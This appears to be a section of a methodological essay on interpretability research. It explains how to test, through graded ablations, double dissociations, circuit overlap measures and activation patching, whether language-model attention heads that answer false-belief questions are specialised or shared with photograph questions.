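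Next, the researchers remove the heads that appeared only on the photograph list. Suppose model A now scores 87% on beliefs and 58% on photographs, drops of 3 and 30 points. Together with the earlier result, this is a double dissociation. It's hard to argue that belief questions are simply more fragile if another ablation of similar severity barely lowers the belief score.

But a part can be specialised without a double dissociation. Suppose belief tasks use everything that photograph tasks use, plus a selection step of their own. Removing the selection step would give model A's first result, but removing anything else in the circuit would harm performance on both tasks, so no removal would harm photograph tasks alone. Researchers would then need another way to rule out unequal difficulty.

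### How unequal difficulty imitates specialisation

Suppose a model uses exactly the same heads to answer belief questions and photograph questions, but when intact it answers the photograph questions by a wider margin. Suppose also that the margins follow a bell curve, and that researchers weaken the heads in equal steps, each lowering the margins by one standard deviation.

| Damage | Belief | Photograph, same heads | Photograph, if it used other heads |
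|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Light | 61% | 91% | 99% |
| Moderate | 24% | 63% | 98% |
| Heavy | 4% | 25% | 98% |

After light damage, belief scores fall by 29 points and photograph scores by 8. A researcher who stopped there would report a single dissociation, even though the damage was identical. With more damage, photograph scores follow almost the same path as belief scores, one damage step later. If the photograph task used other heads, its scores would stay near the top throughout.

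Researchers can ablate in stages by removing 5, 10 and then 20 heads, or by moving each head's output towards its average in four equal steps. They should also record a continuous score such as log-probability. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic. No ablation could have lowered its arithmetic accuracy, so judged by accuracy alone, any head whose removal hurt copying would have looked specialised for copying.

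*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared damage to comprehension with damage to production. It controlled for severity by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's next-word probabilities overall. This is useful because two ablations are easier to compare if they disturb the model equally. The paper also withdrew a statistic that had seemed to link comprehension and production, because a term common to both scores explained the apparent link.

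### What a double dissociation leaves open

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. In the classic example, as *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. The inference traditionally assumes that the mind consists of separate modules, an assumption that critics dispute.

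In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged an artificial network that turned written words into meanings. Damage to one pathway mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage to another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, though neither pathway was dedicated to either kind. Random damage to a single pathway could also produce either pattern.

As the random cases show, someone who tries thousands of ablations will eventually find, by chance, one that impairs answers to belief questions and another that impairs answers to photograph questions, so striking pairs need retesting on new stories. The pathways are a harder problem. They did differ, but they were not divided into one for abstract words and one for concrete words. Similarly, ablating heads that track people's names in a language model could selectively impair its answers to belief questions.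 Photograph stories that also name a person, such as Jenny, would help to catch this.

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociations are not a general method for discovering modules, but that even a single dissociation can rule out every theory that cannot reproduce it. Ablations are more useful here for ruling out theories than for discovering modules. If an ablation makes a model fail questions about beliefs but not questions about photographs that match them in wording and difficulty, full reuse cannot easily explain the result.

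### Counting shared parts

Many studies compare two tasks by counting the parts that matter for both. Suppose a localiser picks out the top 1% of 131,072 units for each task, or 1,311 units. Two random sets of that size would share

1,311 × 1,311 / 131,072 ≈ 13 units

and would rarely share more than 20. Now suppose, again inventing the figure, that the belief and photograph sets share 131. That is ten times chance. It is also 10% of each set, and 5% of the units that appear in either. Researchers call this last measure intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. All three figures are correct, and they leave very different impressions.

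Overlap at ten times chance may still mean little, because some parts appear in the circuits for almost any task. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), every circuit included every MLP block. Removing what all tasks shared cut the circuits to half their size or less, although the same pairs of tasks still overlapped most. Overlap with an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, is therefore a better baseline than overlap with random sets of parts.

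The measured overlap also depends on the search method and the threshold for including a component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that two different methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. In *K-MSHC* (2025), the heads for grammar and arithmetic in Gemma-9B overlapped by about 20% when the threshold admitted weaker heads, but the most critical heads for different tasks were largely distinct.

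High overlap between the heads used for two tasks does not prove that the tasks share a computation. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of a person with a condition such as aphasia. In most cases, the heads for two speaking tasks overlapped more than expected by chance. But in all seven cases with shared heads, removing only those heads did not produce the effect on either task.

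A shared head may also handle different information in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) gave models the same facts and changed only which fact they had to report. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the same heads then responded to different facts and affected later heads differently. It is debatable how far this counts against reuse, because a general-purpose retrieval head should respond to whichever fact the question is about, whether that is Jenny's belief or the content of a photograph.

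Low overlap doesn't prove separation either, because a few important connections can do most of the work for both tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, therefore also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept that circuit's connections intact and replaced the rest of the model's activity with activity from a version of the question that has a different answer. The score is

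faithfulness = (*b* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*)

where *f* is the full model's preference for the right answer, *w* is its preference on the altered question, and *b* is its preference when only the borrowed circuit is intact. If *f* is 4, *w* is −4 and *b* is 2, the borrowed circuit recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the difference.

Kisako and colleagues found that, across five models, language circuits mostly failed at arithmetic and vice versa. A circuit for spelling out sums could also solve them reasonably well, but it did worse once trimmed to the smallest adequate size, so extra connections can make two tasks look more alike than they are.

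### Patching from photographs to beliefs

Patching between tasks is a stronger test than counting shared parts, because it shows whether a signal made for one task works in the other. For example, researchers could copy the signal for reading a photograph into a question about where the chocolate really is. The patch should come before the layers where the answer word appears, or it may only copy the word.

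A failed patch is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling, as in the transfer index, and a patch from a reworded belief story to measure how much new wording alone weakens the effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* makes a useful comparison between heads chosen on a symbolic task and an equal number chosen on ordinary language, testing both sets on the same ordinary-language prompts.

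*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree even in a simple model, so patching doesn't replace ablation. Suppose a model answers "cupboard" whenever the total evidence is above zero, and two heads contribute 0.5 each. Removing either head leaves 0.5, which doesn't change the answer. But replacing one head's 0.5 with −1 from a story whose answer is "fridge" brings the total to −0.5, which does. Because a head can affect the answer without being necessary for it, researchers should remove heads in groups as well as one at a time.

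### Heads, units, subspaces or features

The conclusion can reverse when researchers change the size of the part they remove. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's did. With a different search method, the gap was 5.4 points. When individual neurons were removed instead, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

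The paper also tested sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a set of directions, called features, and describes each activation using only a few of them. In Gemma-2-2B, features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

Attention heads are a sensible place to start, because answering a question about belief depends on moving information from the story to the question. If a head matters for both belief and photograph questions, the next step is to look for separate subspaces within its output, since one head, like one voxel, can contain two mechanisms.

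It is also easy to remove the wrong thing. The model mixes together the outputs of the heads in each layer. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the output after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of one whole head. The results were almost uncorrelated with those from removing heads properly (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

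### Replacing activity without breaking the model

Mean ablation keeps a head's average output and removes only what varies with the story, whereas zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. The choice made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), where removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on maths word problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. But in *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of heads, since ablating either group lowered scores from about 60 to 50.

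The result can also depend on which stories supply the average, a choice that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists among those researchers often leave unstated. If a head sends the same "report the belief" signal in every belief question, an average taken from belief questions would preserve that signal, and the head would seem unimportant. The average should come from a balanced mix of belief, photograph and plain tracking questions.

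Patches can also push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. This divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can produce the expected answer by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models to find out how researchers could detect this. The pathways were inactive on ordinary prompts, but Distributed Alignment Search often found them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", three of the four kinds of pathway accounted for 81% to 100% of the method's successful swaps.

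Rerunning the patched model with later neurons held within the ranges seen in ordinary runs can show whether its answer depended on abnormal activity. If the answer changes back, it did. This check identified most of the false successes, but it often failed when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It is still a better check than measuring how far a patched activation is from normal ones, because the usual distance measures did worse than chance on this task.

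The problem may be rare in practice. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity, with one exception. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was about 30% on one grammar task, in a search that deliberately excluded the directions the model was most likely to use. A belief subspace should pass the same check, and removing it from an ordinary run should make the model's answers worse, which also helps to answer the objection from Sutter and colleagues.

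### Settling the rules first

Before looking at the test half, researchers should write down how many heads they will remove, how they will replace them, which score they will use to decide, and the thresholds for each conclusion. For example, they could call the heads specialised if the belief drop exceeds the photograph drop by at least 15 points and the whole 95% interval for the difference is above 5, and reused if that interval lies between −10 and 10. Any other result would be inconclusive.

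The test needs equal numbers of stories about beliefs and photographs, and equally reliable scores for both, because unequal statistical power can lower the measured overlap, as it did in the brain scans by Scholz and colleagues.

The test should then cover at least three model families and two sizes of each, using only models that can infer a belief from what a character saw. Each model should count as one observation, however many stories it is tested on. Results can differ even between closely related models. The copying heads that failed Huang's specificity test in GPT-2 had counterparts that passed it in DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the same model.

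| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removing belief heads harms belief answers and spares photograph answers at every level of damage | Those heads are specialised for beliefs, if reworded stories give the same result |
| The same, and removing photograph heads has the reverse effect | Stronger evidence, because fragile belief questions cannot explain both results |
| Stored locations transfer from photographs to beliefs, but the selection signal does not, although it works in reworded belief stories | Shared storage with a belief-specific selection step |
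| Neither locations nor selection signals transfer, although both work in reworded belief stories, and ablations separate the two tasks | Specialisation at most steps |
| Both signals transfer, and every ablation harms beliefs and photographs equally within the margin set in advance | Full reuse |
| An ablation harms beliefs, photographs, signs and hypotheticals but spares questions about the current location | Reuse of machinery for alternatives to reality |
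| Only stories in which Jenny sees a change suffer, and the webcam stories do not | A belief-specific step for updating what someone knows |
| An ablation harms every task, including ordinary language | Nothing, because the damage may be general |
| Beliefs suffer more at first, and photographs follow as the damage increases | Nothing, because belief questions may just be more fragile |
| Two circuits share many parts, or few | Nothing without patching or ablation |
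| Removing belief heads does no more harm than removing random heads | Nothing, because the search may have missed the important heads or others may have compensated |
| Patches fail between beliefs and photographs, and also between differently worded belief stories | Nothing, because the change of wording may explain the failure |
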